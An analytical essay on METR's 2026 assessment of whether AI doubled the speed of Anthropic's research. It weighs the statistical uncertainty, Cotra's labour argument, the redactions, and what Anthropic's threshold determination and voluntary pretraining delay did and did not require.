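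METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

When METR looked at the July models, it found that research might already have doubled in speed, but it also agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. An early-warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low, so crossing one isn't evidence that the current models are unsafe.

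Anthropic's estimates in the autumn were lower. In September it reported no sustained doubling due to AI in the Mythos 5.1 system card, and a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, according to thezvi. In the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the estimate was 1.7 times.

In its original prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened to it and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

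| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet reached |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may notice an acceleration too late |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has done so before, and may soon meet the threshold |
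| 5 November | METR's assessment | About double |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, judging by future models and the overall rate of progress |

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more internal data than outsiders normally see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute growth, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model.

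METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, so that it could place unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Adding the three models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9, so an outsider who tracked only public releases would have estimated a slower pace.

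It also meant Anthropic kept finishing models while METR was studying it. An annual or even quarterly review of research speed would have the same problem.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

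The wider range is the better guide. Brinsa points out that the statistical interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies across test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including every developer's models gives an acceleration of only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

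Sceptics have also asked whether the line on METR's chart became steeper. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart in several ways and found that a single large jump with the first Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's data count against a jump with no later acceleration.

METR's recent trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 (29 ÷ 1.9). Suppose a company gained 29 points last year. Either a one-time jump or a steeper slope could produce that total, but they would lead to very different forecasts.

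| What happened last year | Points to expect next year | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth of 15 points and a one-off jump of 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Growth at 1.63 times the old rate and a smaller jump | 25 | 1.63 |
| A lasting rise in the rate | 29 | 1.9 |

No row quite reaches a doubling, which would take about 30.5 points. More data will help only slowly to tell the last two rows apart, because they differ by about two points after six months, and the uncertainty interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was almost eleven points wide.

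The index is also narrower than Anthropic's threshold, which refers to *overall* AI capabilities. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a language model can grade. It warned that progress on "messy" tasks might not have sped up as much, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If each kind of task counted for half of overall progress, and progress had doubled in speed on well-specified tasks but not sped up at all on messy ones, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. The equal weighting is invented, but nobody has a better one.

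METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Still, if a company had to prove a doubling beyond reasonable doubt, this evidence wouldn't be enough.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration, because compute had not begun to grow faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

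The public evidence for the 80 percent figure is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji on how much more productive the best internal model made them. The average answer was about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

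By METR's central figures, AI has less than doubled the rate of progress when measured against one of the policy's two baselines, the rate Anthropic would *now* expect without significant AI help. Suppose progress runs at twice the old rate and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would still run at 1.2 times the old rate because of hiring and other factors, so AI has made research only 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

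If AI still accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, research would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. AI would then account for 1.33 of the extra 1.67. That speed is within METR's range but well above its central estimate for October, so on this strict reading the central estimate does not meet the threshold, even though almost everyone describes it as a doubling. It would meet the threshold on a looser reading, in which the expected rate is simply the old trend.

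### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it probably already had. She summarised the rule as double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is the looser reading. She considered the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

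Her main argument is that researchers must have sped up far more than the models have. Better algorithms account for only part of overall progress, so she estimates that they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra chips, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times the labour.

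Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. She then raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace.

The answer is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If computing power supplies half of normal progress, as in Anthropic's illustration, an overall multiple of *k* requires algorithms to improve 2*k* − 1 times as fast. If labour has a share *α* in algorithmic research, the necessary labour multiple is

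(2*k* − 1)^(1/*α*)

| Overall speed | Labour share of two thirds | Labour share of one half | Labour share of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

These figures treat AI as the only cause and leave out the extra labour needed for harder discoveries. Over the range that METR considers unsurprising, they run from 2 to 125. Cotra's ten is a reasonable central guess, though she calls it very uncertain. It roughly matches the employees' twelve, but the match adds little support if the polls are as weak as METR thinks.

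She also argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's findings give this some support, since it saw no major limits on algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about those limits several times during the study and isn't confident in its answer. thezvi was less surprised than Cotra and notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it expected.

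### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this material, but not what it was. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

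Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks.

This is a good argument against publishing methods for speeding up research, but not against sharing them with a government, which could read the full report in confidence. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the report. METR itself noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, so evaluators that depend on companies for access have a reason to soften their criticism.

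### A determination about models that don't exist yet

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. A day later it announced that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the threshold measures the speed of progress across a series of models, which no single model can double by itself.

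Using a forecast was sensible because Anthropic had just admitted that it noticed one acceleration only after it had happened. If the July models did cross the threshold, the company took 118 days to declare it, which at double speed is enough time for almost eight months of normal progress.

But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but the redactions kept it from describing them. Anthropic also said that it was still assessing the data and the implications. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who didn't read the prospectus could easily have missed the news.

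On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside Anthropic and its standing under the policy. Readers could judge the determination only if that report gave the forecast as a number with a date. In the jump-or-slope example, a prediction of 30 points over the next year would be easy to score, unlike a prediction of "dramatic acceleration".

### What the policy required and what Anthropic chose

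Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development by the time it crossed the threshold. The largest security goal on its public roadmap isn't due until 1 July 2027, almost eight months after the determination.

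Anthropic's clearest new duty is to get outside review of risk reports that leave out too much for readers to judge. METR's November findings show how easily a report could leave out that much. But the duty applies only when a model has met the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model. On a narrow reading, the determination of 10 November didn't trigger any review. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating every model it finishes after that date as covered.

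Anthropic did more than it was required to do. Its main voluntary step, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times also reports that the company recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

| Step | Did crossing the threshold require it? |
|---|---|
| Progress on security, monitoring and alignment tests | Planned, with no halt if it is late |
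| Outside review of a heavily redacted risk report | Yes, once the report covers a model past the threshold |
| METR's study of research speed | No, Anthropic invited it beforehand |
| Delay to pretraining | No |
| Pause in general releases | No |
| Later full internal use of one frontier model | No |
| 14-day wait before a new model improves its successors | No |

Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. One flaw that exposes the model's weights could matter more than all the rest, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

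The delay is modest. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year and otherwise ran at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before over the whole year (1.9 × 46 ÷ 52). Progress would have to stop for almost 25 weeks to bring the year's average back to the old rate. This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because researchers can improve algorithms and continue training existing models while the next pretraining run waits. The pause in releases doesn't slow research inside the company, though it gives outsiders some protection from misuse.

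### Speed measured, readiness not

Amodei said the delay did not follow any safety or security incident. He tied its end to safety and security progress and did not promise to wait until research slowed to some multiple. Resuming therefore depends on readiness and not on the doubling threshold.

I can see why, since a company can't tell from a speed of 1.9 or 2.1 which safeguard to fix. To know that, Anthropic would need something like the ledger of dates, with a pass mark for each safeguard, and the coverage of Amodei's announcement includes none.

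The original plan for METR's study included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety, which would have given the public a little information about how the two compared. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny. The split would have shown whether the company was using its faster research for both purposes, though it would not have measured readiness, since computing power used for safety may achieve nothing. Outsiders now have no evidence about this split comparable to the eleven weeks of evidence they have about speed.

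The threshold had some use. It gave METR a definite claim to test, and the dispute over the 1.97 figure led to a more careful account than "significantly faster" would have. Anthropic also declared the threshold met when the evidence would have let it argue otherwise, even though the timing was inconvenient because it was about to list its shares. That counts against the fear that a developer will always find a reason to deny meeting a threshold.

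### How far one company's experience reaches

Anthropic might have postponed pretraining even if its policy had never mentioned a doubling. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, two months before the determination, and he presented the delay as a first step towards the laws he wants. We therefore can't conclude from the delay that speed thresholds make companies slow down.

Other companies may not be as open. Anthropic published its determination in a prospectus, where companies have strong legal reasons to disclose known risks to investors. A developer that isn't selling shares might keep the same finding to itself. If a developer refused METR's requests for data, outsiders could measure only its public models.

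METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so the case also doesn't show how fast other developers are moving. The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, is based on the models the others have disclosed. The true figure could be higher if OpenAI also has several unreleased models.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, after falling below their offer price of $83 the week before. That might mean investors will tolerate a short pause, but a share price can move that much in a morning for many reasons. Six weeks is also an easy test. A delay that continued past January while a competitor released a better model would be much stronger evidence of what the company is willing to give up.
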